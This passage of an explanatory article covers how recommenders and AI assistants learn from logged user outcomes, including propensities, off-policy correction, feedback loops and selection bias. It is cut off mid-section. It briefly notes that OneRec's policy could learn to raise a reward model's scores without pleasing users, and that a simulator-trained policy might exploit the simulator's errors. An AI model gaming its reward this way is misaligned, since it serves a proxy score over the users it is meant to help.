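# Learning from logged user outcomes: model updates, selection bias and feedback loops, from recommenders to AI research assistants

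## What an outcome log records, and the loop it belongs to

Learning from logged user outcomes means improving an AI system with records of what it showed or told people and what they did next. Online shops, news sites and streaming services have for years logged what they recommended and what people clicked on, then trained the next version of the recommender on the log. Some makers of coding assistants now do much the same with accepted suggestions and follow-up messages. The data cost little to collect and come from real users with real aims, but they also depend on the system's earlier choices.

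### Two records

ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop, ran a seven-day experiment in November 2019, and the log is now a public dataset of about 26 million rows. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) includes a few sample rows. In one of them, the shop showed a visitor item 32 in the middle of three slots, and the visitor clicked. The row also contains coded features of the visitor, such as age and gender, scores based on the visitor's past clicks, and the number 0.0871.

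The visitor's features and past clicks are the *context*, the information available to the system when it acted. Showing item 32 in the middle slot is the *action*, and the click is the *outcome*. The 0.0871 is the *propensity*, the probability that the system would put item 32 in that slot for that visitor. Another sample row has a propensity of 0.0125, or one in 80. This matches a rule that picks each of the 80 items in the shop's largest campaign with equal probability, and ZOZOTOWN ran such a rule on part of its traffic.

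Records from a research assistant have a similar structure. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, released a log from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's assistant for finding and summarising papers. For a search such as "Enzymatic electrolysis", the log records the query and its time (context), the papers that the tool listed and their positions (action), and any clicks on links to those papers (outcome). It doesn't record propensities, so an outsider cannot tell how likely the tool was to put a particular paper in third place. The public version also doesn't identify users, so an outsider cannot tell which queries came from the same person.

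### Policies and what they are worth

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that stores every interaction as a tuple (x, a, r, p), where x is the context, a is the action, r is the outcome as a number (the "reward"), and p is the propensity.

Someone has to choose the number r. For clicks, it can be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The choice is less obvious for Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing, which also counts as an action. If the chance of acceptance is q, the average r for a suggestion is 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q), which is above zero exactly when q is above 25%. Showing nothing is better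 when q is below 25%, which is often the case.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick an action in a given context. It can be random, so it is written as π(a | x), the probability of action a given context x. The *logging policy* is the one that was running when the log was collected, and the propensity p is the probability it gave to the action it took. Suppose a news site has ten articles and a favourite among them for each reader. It shows the favourite 90% of the time and otherwise draws one of the ten at random. The favourite then has a propensity of 0.91 (the 0.9, plus a tenth of the remaining 0.1), and each of the others has 0.01.

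The *value* of a policy is the average outcome to expect if that policy chose the actions:

V(π) = Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · q(x, a), summed over all contexts x and actions a,

where P(x) is how often context x comes up and q(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in that context. When the policy in question also collected the log, estimating V is easy: take the mean of r. In ZOZOTOWN's largest campaign, visitors clicked 0.35% of the time under the equal-chance rule and 0.50% under a rule that favoured items with good click records. Those are *on-policy* estimates, because each rule's value comes from its own data.

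Usually the policy of interest is one that nobody has run yet. Estimating its value from another policy's log is called *off-policy* evaluation, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the step before live testing of a new recommender. The plain mean of the log no longer works, because the two policies show items in different proportions. Suppose there are two items, with click rates of 1% and 3%, and the logging policy shows the weaker one 90% of the time. The log averages 1.2%. A new policy that shows the better item 90% of the time has a value of 2.8%, and collecting more data under the old policy won't close the gap. Reweighting the rows by their propensities can correct the proportions, which is why the log stores p.

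The logged probability p must also belong to the same decision as the logged action, which is easy to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors at the news portal MSN sometimes locked a story in place, which could override the system's choice. Typical systems record only the override, so the log pairs the editors' action with a probability from a different decision.

### One action, one outcome

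The formula for V needs q(x, a) for every action the policy might take, but each row of the log records the outcome of only one. The ZOZOTOWN visitor clicked on item 32, and we cannot know what that visitor would have done if shown item 33 in the same slot at the same moment.

The standard name for this is *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who pulls one arm learns nothing about what the others would have paid. Similarly, a click on a sports article doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on the politics article that the site left out. Ordinary labelled data don't have this limitation, since the label "dog" on a photograph is enough to mark any possible answer right or wrong.

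In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) describe the log as both biased and incomplete. It has too many of the actions that the old system favoured, and it has no outcomes for the alternatives to each logged action. Reweighting helps with the bias, but it can't help with an action that the logging policy never takes, because the log has no rows for that action. They point out that in such a case it is easy to construct examples where learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data.

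### Kinds of outcome

Outcomes differ in ways that matter a good deal once a model trains on them.

Some outcomes are explicit, meaning the user deliberately states a preference with a rating or a "Not interested" button. Others are implicit, meaning the system infers the preference from actions such as viewing, saving or skipping. Implicit outcomes are far more plentiful. Asta's users, for example, gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of its reports. But the two kinds overlap more than the textbook definitions suggest. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media feeds such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and often found them clicking or skipping on purpose to influence what the feed showed next. The paper opens with a user who skips videos she normally enjoys because she wants more variety, so it would be a mistake for a recommender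 to treat her skips as dislike.

Outcomes also differ in when they arrive. A click comes within seconds. At Spotify, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, so they measured engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. A newly released show has no 60-day figure yet, so they predicted it from the days already observed and updated the prediction as more data came in. If positive outcomes arrive sooner for some actions than for others, a system that learns from whatever has arrived so far will favour the faster ones. Agarwal and colleagues mention clickbait as an example. Their system holds every record back for the same fixed time before training on it.

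Users may also not be in a position to judge the answers they rate. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers from chatbots with web search. On a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), and so were irrelevant ones (0.273). The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that voters were not checking the sources.

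Specialists seem to judge citations differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by researchers who had access to the cited papers. These researchers preferred a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in citation count between two answers made the answer with more citations 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The study did not test whether the citations supported the claims, and its questions were all scientific, so it does not directly contradict the Search Arena result. Still, it suggests that the value of a vote depends heavily on who is voting and what the question is about, and a log seldom records either in enough detail.

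These properties vary independently, so an implicit outcome that takes two months can be a much better judgment than an explicit one.

| Outcome | Explicit or implicit | When it arrives | Could the user judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not interested" on a post | Explicit | At once | Yes, it is a matter of taste |
| Vote between two answers with citations | Explicit | At once | Only by reading the sources |
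| Accepting a code suggestion | Implicit | Within seconds | Partly; a bug may surface later |
| Listening to a podcast for 60 days | Implicit | After two months | Yes |

### The cycle

A log is one stage of a loop. The operator logs what happens when the system serves users, trains a new version on that log, and deploys it. The operator then records what happens when the new version serves users in the next log.

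The time each round of the loop takes varies widely, and Cursor is at the fast end. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a round of about five hours for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. Cursor's Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, takes one and a half to two hours per step.

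Cursor has a technical reason to hurry. It trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which lets the model act with some randomness and then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The calculation is valid only for actions sampled from the model being updated. After one update, the old samples come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new model to users to get fresh ones. Training on data from the current model is called *on-policy*, and training on data from an older or different model is called *off-policy*. The Composer team expects off-policy data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

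However, a loop that closes in five hours can only use outcomes that arrive within five hours, so it could not use Spotify's 60-day measure. Fresh data is also still bandit feedback, because even Tab's newest log has no outcomes for the suggestions that Tab did not make.

### Three separate faults

People use the word "bias" for several different problems with this kind of data. Outcomes may be missing for some actions, the recorded outcome may measure the wrong thing, or earlier versions of the model may have shaped the data. Distinguishing these problems matters because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

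Suppose the editors of a news site always show politics to adults and sport to teenagers. Advertisers pay per click and the publisher cares about nothing else, so clicks are the right measure. No model has ever run on the site. The log's only fault is that it lacks some outcomes, such as whether adults would click on sport. Showing sport to some adults at random would fill that gap.

Now suppose the publisher pays a panel of readers to go through every article and mark the ones they would click on. The data has no gaps, and there is still no model. But the publisher now wants readers to renew their subscriptions, and the panel's marks overrate clickbait by that standard. Random assignment would not help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong outcome.

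A navigation app shows more clearly than a news site how a model can shape its own data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes an app that predicts the fastest route for a crowd leaving a concert. Many drivers take that route, and it jams. If sensors timed the traffic on every road, recommended or not, no outcome would be missing, and travel time is exactly what drivers care about. Yet the next version of the app would still train on traffic that the current version helped to create. Forecasts that influence what they predict are called "performative", and *Performative Prediction* (2020) counts recommendations among them because they shape the preferences they are meant to predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) adds chatbots and AI assistants to the examples.

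Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, find that feedback loops can perpetuate or reinforce a model's biases but can also reduce them. The jam after the concert is an example of a prediction that made itself wrong, whereas a recommender that shapes users' taste may make its own predictions come true.

Missing outcomes and feedback are the easiest pair to confuse, because in most deployed systems the logging policy was an earlier model, whose choices determined which outcomes were recorded. If a recommender never tries anything new, the outcomes it logs will keep confirming its existing estimates of what people like. But either problem can occur without the other. The editors' rule left outcomes missing although no model was involved, and the navigation app changed its own training data although no outcomes were missing.

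## How recommenders turn logged outcomes into model updates

Recommenders mostly use their logs in one of two ways. Some train a model to predict what users will do with an item and rank items by its predictions. Others adjust the recommending policy so that it more often picks the kind of item that users responded to. Both approaches are used within the same kind of long pipeline, and the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is one example. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that in August 2026 the company published the code that ranks and filters the feed and the parameters that weigh one signal against another.

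### From a request to a new model

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. This step, called *retrieval*, has to be fast and rough because the full pool is far too large to score. X says the candidates come mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts that a model called Phoenix finds in a global pool. A post that retrieval misses isn't shown to the user, so it produces no outcomes to log, however good it is.

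*Ranking* then gives each candidate a score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes the rest of the chain. The system selects 50 posts but shows only 35, so that it can replace any that visibility checks remove after ranking. Several hand-written rules also change the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The policy that produces the log is therefore the whole chain, including these rules, and not just the model.

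The system then logs *impressions*, which are records that it showed a particular item to a particular user. It has to log them at the end of the chain. If X logged all 50 selected posts as impressions, the next model would be trained as if users had ignored 15 posts that never reached their screens. The log should also keep the context as it was when the model scored the post, because X can reuse a batch of scored posts for three minutes, and the user may like or mute something in that time.

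Outcomes arrive after the impression, as separate events. A program matches each click or reply to its impression, usually by an identifier. An impression with no click after a set waiting time counts as a non-click. Each resulting row becomes a training example with a context, an action and one or more outcomes. The operator then trains a new version of the model, often by continuing to train the current one on the newest rows.

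Before releasing the new version, the operator can run it on a later part of the log and compare its predictions with what people did. This catches a broken model with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the model would recommend better items, because the log only contains outcomes for items the old system chose. So the operator runs an A/B test, giving a random group of users the new version while the others keep the old one. If the results are good enough, everyone gets the new version.

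*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a limitation of A/B testing a training method in its account of YouTube. The test groups were small, so nearly all the data that trained the new model came from users of the old one. The test therefore measured how well the new method learned from the old system's choices, whereas after release the method has to learn from its own.

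### Predicting outcomes and weighing them

The usual way to fit a click predictor is to minimise the *log loss*. For one row of the log, with c = 1 for a click and c = 0 for no click, and with p as the model's predicted chance of a click, it is

loss = −[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)].

If the model predicted a 10% chance of a click, the loss is 2.30 if the user clicked and 0.11 if not (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over all rows. Among rows with identical inputs, the total is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share that ended in a click, so a model with enough data and flexibility ends up predicting click rates.

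That model doesn't yet recommend anything. Jeunen, Mykhaylov and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Bandit Feedback*, call this the standard statistical approach, in which prediction comes first and the decision is a separate step. With several outcomes to consider, the decision usually rests on a weighted sum:

score(x, a) = w₁ · p₁(x, a) + w₂ · p₂(x, a) + … ,

where each p is the predicted chance of one outcome and each w is a weight. Phoenix makes about sixty such predictions for every post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The model learns the probabilities from the log, but the weights are settings in a configuration file.

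The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. If the model gives this viewer a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the report term subtracts 0.023, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like would add. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

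Changing the weights can reverse a ranking without any change to the model. Suppose it makes these predictions for one user and two posts, and that likes have a weight of 0.5:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| A provocative opinion | 6% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.18 |

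Raising the weight of a reply from 1 to 5 moves the opinion above the photo, with the order changing at 3.5. Negative outcomes can reverse this. At a weight of −43.2, a 0.2% chance that the user marks the opinion "not interested" would lower its score by 0.086 and put the photo first again.

These weights have changed a lot. In 2023 Twitter published what the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes as the first engagement formula from a major platform. By the figures in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a predicted reply then weighed as much as 54 predicted likes. In August 2026 it weighed as much as ten. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* has followed the releases since and lists five values for "not interested" between August and December, from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect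 the order of posts, and the weight of a like rose to 0.708 in the same period, so the more negative value doesn't necessarily mean a larger penalty. If the August figures for "not interested" and likes belong together, "not interested" went from about 86 likes to about 79.

X cannot determine from its logs how many likes a reply is worth. Someone has to set that value by deciding what the feed is for, and engagement is a doubtful guide to that decision. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users whose feeds amplified posts at odds with their own values.

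### Changing the policy directly

The other kind of update trains the model as a policy π(a | x) to raise its average reward, so there is no separate decision step. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm. YouTube's recommender is the best-documented early case of its use at scale.

In a single context x, the value of the policy is Σ π(a | x) · q(x, a), summed over all actions. To improve it, we need to know how it changes as the model's parameters θ change. The change in π(a | x) equals π(a | x) times the change in log π(a | x), which turns the sum into an average over actions drawn from the policy. Each logged row then supplies one sample of that average, and the update is

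θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | x),

where R is the reward that followed action a, η is a small step size, and the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes a more likely. A recommendation with a high reward gets a large push and one with zero reward gets none. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, pushing one item up pushes others down.

Chen and colleagues applied REINFORCE to a catalogue of millions of videos. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, condensed the user's history into a list of numbers, and an output layer converted these into a probability for every video. The system was one of many that retrieved candidate videos for YouTube's home page and side panel, and a separate model ranked them.

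YouTube couldn't train on-policy as Cursor does, because its logs came from older versions of its recommender and from other recommenders. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old system's probability of choosing it.

A simulation in their paper shows what happens without the correction. Ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the logging policy favors low-reward items, showing the worst 18% of the time and the best 2%. The uncorrected policy ends up choosing each item with probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the logging policy showed it. It picks the two middle items most, at about 14% each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the logging policy and 10 for the corrected policy, which always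 chooses the best item.

YouTube also had to fill a page, so a policy that put all its probability on one excellent video would be of little use. YouTube therefore rewarded a video for appearing anywhere among K draws from the policy. This multiplies the update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's probability under the policy. With K = 16, the value YouTube used, the update for a good video with a 1% probability is almost 14 times as large as before. At 30% the factor is below 0.1, so training barely changes that video's probability and other good videos can gain some. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that each video's reward doesn't depend on its neighbours, neither of which is quite true of a real page.

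In live tests, importance weights alone did not significantly change the time viewers spent watching, although viewers watched 0.53% more videos and the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos nearly tripled. Adding the correction for a full page raised watching time by 0.85% over that version. When the team later set K back to 1 for a test group, watching time fell by 0.66%, which is good evidence that the gain was real. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the gains from successive tests can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

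### What to do with a non-click

In the log loss, a non-click is evidence that pulls the prediction down. In YouTube's update it does nothing directly, since videos that users didn't click got a reward of zero. Jeunen and colleagues object that this throws away useful information about what not to repeat. They tried several methods in a simulated shop with ten items and found that the policy method did best with little data, while the click predictor caught up as the log grew. A combination stood out:

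loss = (1 − α) · policy loss + α · log loss,

with α between 0 and 1 setting how much the non-clicks count. Ten items is a tiny catalogue, so the result may not carry over to millions. Another remedy is to make the reward itself negative, as Cursor does for rejected suggestions, so that the same policy gradient makes them less likely.

A non-click can also mean that the user never noticed the item. Suppose an article near the bottom of a page gets 100 impressions, 20 people scroll down far enough to see it, and 4 of them click. Its click rate is 4% of impressions but 20% of the people who saw it, and a model trained on the first rate will keep it at the bottom. Chen and colleagues left unclicked videos out of their summary of a user's history partly because the user may not have noticed them.

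A retrieval model trained only on impressions learns to distinguish between plausible items that an earlier system had selected, but at retrieval it has to reject millions of irrelevant ones. Designers often address this by sampling random items from the catalogue and treating them as negatives. Most of them are, but the sample occasionally includes an item the user would have loved.

### How long to wait

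How long a recommender waits before it labels an outcome determines which purchases the model can learn from. For example, suppose a shop recommends socks and a sofa. Of the people who see the socks, 4% buy them, always on the same day. Of those who see the sofa, 5% buy it, but three in five of these buyers take more than a day to decide. A model trained on labels recorded after one day will estimate the sofa's purchase rate at 2% and rank the socks above it. If the shop waits a month, the model will rank them correctly, but it will have no labels for products added in the past month.

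YouTube added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours after each recommendation, and new events reached the training data within 24 hours. The window allowed for slow clicks and also gave a video credit for what the user watched afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A longer window would capture more of a video's real effect, but also more unrelated influences, such as whether the user had the evening free.

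A shop can also train immediately by provisionally labelling each impression "no purchase" and adding a corrected row if the customer later buys. Impressions that lead to a purchase then appear in the training data twice, with opposite labels, and the shop has to adjust for the double counting. Spotify avoids the wait for podcasts by predicting the 60-day figure from the first days, which works as long as early behaviour predicts later behaviour well.

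### Generative recommenders and simulated users

X still predicts outcomes and adds up the predictions, much as Twitter did in 2023, though with a larger model. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has made a bigger change with its system OneRec, which replaces the chain of retrieval and ranking with one generative model. The model represents each video as a short string of codes and generates the codes of the next videos to show, roughly as a language model generates words. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test on 5% of traffic in two feeds with 400 million daily users. The generative model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, matched the full multi-stage system it was built to replace.

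The rewards for that training came from a reward model, which predicts how users will respond, and those predictions were used in place of real responses. In effect, the outcome predictor of the older pipeline now trains the policy. Unlike a raw log, a reward model can score any video that OneRec generates, including ones that nobody has seen. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two drawbacks. Generating fresh recommendations for scoring took so much computing power that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users, and the policy could learn to raise the reward model's scores without pleasing users.

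Once OneRec was fully deployed, the log contained people's reactions to its own recommendations, and Kuaishou could train on those directly. It adjusted the signal for video length, since a long video collects more seconds of watching than a short one that people like just as much. In a live comparison, training on real reactions raised time in the app by 0.299% and watching time by 0.610%, against 0.269% and 0.537% with the reward model. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a company with enough traffic loses nothing by going back to training on logged reactions, though the log again covers only what the system showed.

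*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) stays closer to YouTube's design and also trains a retrieval policy entirely on old logs. Chen and colleagues used only the importance weight of the current recommendation, while this method multiplies the weights of several successive recommendations because a different policy would have led the user through a different sequence.

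Another option is to simulate the user. Bandit feedback is limiting because a policy learns best by comparing several items for the same user at the same moment. To get around this, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a language model on 435,000 examples from a short-video platform, each with a history of 150 earlier videos and reactions. Given a history and a new item, the model predicts whether the user will like, share, save or dislike the item, and what comment they might leave.

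A second, smaller model then learns to recommend books, films and local businesses by training with the simulator. It proposes eight items for one history, and the simulator rates each from 1 to 5. An item's reward is its rating minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best item gets about +1.6 and the worst about −1.6. Every group whose ratings differ therefore contains negative examples, which YouTube's version of REINFORCE lacked.

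On a multiple-choice test of which book a user had preferred, the small model was right 41.9% of the time when the simulator supplied its rewards and 39.9% when a general-purpose reward model did. OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025, scored 37.2%. The simulator therefore seems to have some usable knowledge of individual tastes, which transferred from Chinese videos to English book reviews. It is still imprecise, and correctly predicted the exact star rating a reader gave a book about a third of the time.

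Li, Xu and colleagues have not tested the method on live users. Their longer trial, with ten recommendations in a row, also used the simulator in place of real users, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would also have scored highly. The simulator learned from an ordinary log, so when it rates a video that the platform would never have shown to someone with a given history, it is extrapolating, and there is no recorded reaction to check the rating against.

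## Selection bias: outcomes are seen only for what was shown

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when cases with recorded outcomes differ systematically from cases without them. Nearly every outcome log has some of it. Gaps in a log do little harm when they are unrelated to the outcomes. If a server failure deletes a random tenth of a film site's rows, the remaining rows give roughly the same click rates, with slightly more noise.

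### Four sources

The most obvious selection bias is *exposure bias*, which comes from the system's own choice of what to show. The system records outcomes only for the items it shows, and these aren't a random sample of the catalogue because it picked them for their predicted appeal.

*Self-selection* would remain even if everyone browsed the whole catalogue, because people watch films they expect to like and rate only some of those. A horror film's average of 4.2 stars may come almost entirely from horror fans, so it is a poor guide to how much other people would like the film.

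*Position bias* affects items that the system showed where few people looked. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, a paper on the online fashion shop Zalando, Dzhoha, Kurennoy and colleagues set out the usual model, in which a user clicks on an item exactly when they see it and find it relevant. The position bias at place k is the probability that the user sees an item there, which researchers often take to be proportional to k^(−β). With β = 1, people see the tenth item a tenth as often as the first.

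*Confounding* occurs when a hidden cause affects both what the system shows and the outcome. Say the site's staff promote Christmas films in December, when people are at home and watch more of everything. The promoted films would have done well anyway, but an analyst whose log has no dates will credit the promotion. With dates, the analyst could account for the season by comparing promoted and unpromoted films within the same month.

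Real logs usually mix several of these. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes cases where the system alone determines which outcomes are observed from cases where users also influence this. An operator can log the probability that the system would show a film, but an analyst has to estimate the probability that a user would choose to rate it.

### Missing not at random

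Statisticians have exact terms for harmless and harmful gaps, and Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, apply them to recommenders. Let X be the complete table of ratings, one for every user and item, including all those that nobody ever entered. Let R be a table of the same shape, with 1 where the log has the rating and 0 where it doesn't. The ratings are *missing completely at random* if

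P(R | X) = P(R),

so that the pattern of gaps is unrelated to any rating. They are *missing at random* if

P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs),

where X_obs is the recorded part of X, so that the pattern may depend on ratings in the log but not on the missing ones. (Both definitions also require the parameters that govern the gaps to be separate from those that govern the ratings.) When the second condition fails, the data are *missing not at random*. The simplest way for it to fail is that the chance of a rating being absent depends on the rating itself.

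The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strict rule. Suppose the film site asks everyone who liked a film to rate its sequel, but asks only one in ten of those who didn't. The half of the audience who liked the original would give the sequel 4 stars on average, and the other half would give it 2. The true average is 3, but the average in the log is 3.82. Because the gaps depend only on a recorded opinion, an analyst can correct this by averaging each group separately and taking the mean of the two. Marlin and colleagues show more generally that when gaps depend only on recorded data, a model fitted by maximum likelihood to the recorded ratings alone is unbiased.

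If the site instead asks everyone, and people who disliked the sequel don't answer, the log might contain exactly the same ratings of the sequel, but no one could tell from it how many low ratings are missing.

### A log that favours the worse method

Selection can reverse a comparison as well as shift an average. For example, an assistant with two methods for answering queries, A and B, has handled 800 easy queries and 200 hard ones. It used A on 90% of the easy queries and 10% of the hard ones, and B on the rest.

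| Method | Successes on easy queries | Successes on hard queries | Successes on all its queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 576 of 720 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 580 of 740 (78%) |
| B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 122 of 260 (47%) |

B is better than A on both easy and hard queries, yet its overall success rate is 31 points lower because only 31% of its queries were easy, compared with 97% of A's. Difficulty changes the success rate by 55 or 60 points, while the choice of method changes it by 5 or 10, so the overall rates in the last column mostly reflect how hard each method's queries were. If each method handled all 1,000 queries, B would succeed 74% of the time and A 68%.

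A less lopsided assignment can still put A and B in the wrong order. If A had handled 60% of the easy queries and 40% of the hard ones, its overall rate would be 71.4% and B's would be 70.0%.

The operator can discover this only if the log records difficulty. In that case, the missing outcomes (how A would have done on B's queries, and B on A's) are missing at random, because only difficulty decided which method ran. If the log doesn't record it, difficulty is a hidden confounder, and the operator, who has only the 78% and the 47%, would naturally drop B.

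This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. *The Simpson’s Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) cites a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure for 83%. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower because doctors had tended to use it for large stones, which are harder to treat.

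### Ratings people chose to give

To measure self-selection, researchers need two sets of ratings, one that people volunteered and one for items drawn at random. Marlin and colleagues collected the second kind in 2006 from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Each participant rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and the researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had already entered while listening. The analysis covered 5,400 users with at least ten earlier ratings.

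Ratings of four and five stars were several times rarer among the random songs. In the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song on both occasions, the two ratings agreed well, so changes of mind don't explain the difference. Among participants, 94% said they very often rate a song they love, 78% a song they hate, and only 37% a song they feel neutral about. A correction that assumed the missing ratings were simply the low ones would therefore be wrong in the middle of the scale.

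Marlin and colleagues caution that a difference between two averages could arise even if the ratings were missing at random, given a rich enough model of the listeners. LaunchCast users could also steer their stations towards music they liked, so the volunteered ratings reflect what the service played as well as what people chose to rate. But 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it, which is close to a description of data missing not at random.

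Schnabel and colleagues tested how much this affects a model. They trained on the volunteered Yahoo ratings and tested on the random ones. They also built a second dataset of their own design by asking 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random.

An ordinary model trained on the volunteered ratings had a mean squared error of 1.891 on the random songs and 1.202 on the random coats. The same type of model, trained with extra weight on the kinds of rating that people seldom volunteer, had errors of 0.989 and 1.093. The weights would have had nothing to correct if the volunteered ratings had been a fair sample. The Yahoo song result probably overstates the effect a little, because its weights were based partly on a small share of the random ratings, which the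 ordinary model never used. The coat weights used no random ratings, and they reduced the error by 9%.

Self-selection also distorts the evaluation of models. In a simulation with a complete table of film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues revealed 5% of the table, with one-star ratings 64 times less likely to appear than four- or five-star ones. This roughly reproduced the mix of ratings in a real film dataset. They then compared two deliberately flawed predictors. The first mistook some four-star films for five-star films. The second mistook the same number of one-star films for five-star films, so half of its top predictions were films the user would hate. The first predictor's true average error was 0.026 stars, and the second's was 0.102. Measured on the revealed ratings, the errors were 0.173 and 0.011, so the much worse predictor appeared to have less than a tenth of the other's error.

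### Where people look, and what they trust

The classic evidence for position bias comes from an experiment in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), which recorded students' clicks and eye movements while they answered ten questions using Google. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Attention fell sharply after the sixth or seventh result, where they had to scroll.

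The first result may have been better than the others, so the researchers ran a second phase with 22 students. Some got Google's normal results, some got the top two swapped, and some got the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected that results had been manipulated. Other people judged how promising each result looked, without knowing its position.

When students saw the results in the normal order and clicked on just one of the top two, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where it was more promising, but chose the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where it was more promising. After the swap, they chose a better second result in 7 of 17 cases. The numbers are small, but the pattern held in both conditions. Joachims and colleagues call it *trust bias*, because students seem to have relied on Google to put the best result first. It also complicates the usual model of position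 bias, in which a click requires only seeing an item and finding it relevant, because under that model two results that people see equally often should get clicks in proportion to their relevance.

Clicks still carried information. When the results were shown in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so students did look further down for better results. Comparing clicked results with skipped ones also worked fairly well. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, we can reasonably infer that the third looked better. These inferences agreed with the human judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. However, this method only ranks results the student had probably looked at and gives no information about those further down.

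Position also matters on a modern shopping site, though perhaps less than expected. At Zalando, Dzhoha and colleagues trained a ranking model on 250 million sessions, with each item's position as an extra input so that the model could separate an item's appeal from its placement. They then fixed that input at a default value when ranking. In a live test lasting several weeks, the average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and purchases and other interactions spread over more of the catalogue. Position had apparently been pushing popular items up the ranking, but removing some of that effect did not significantly change engagement or the financial measures.

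### Offline tests that reward resemblance

Researchers who cannot run live tests usually score a model by how well it ranks items that users liked in a held-back part of the log. If a deployed recommender collected the log, a new model can score well by resembling that recommender.

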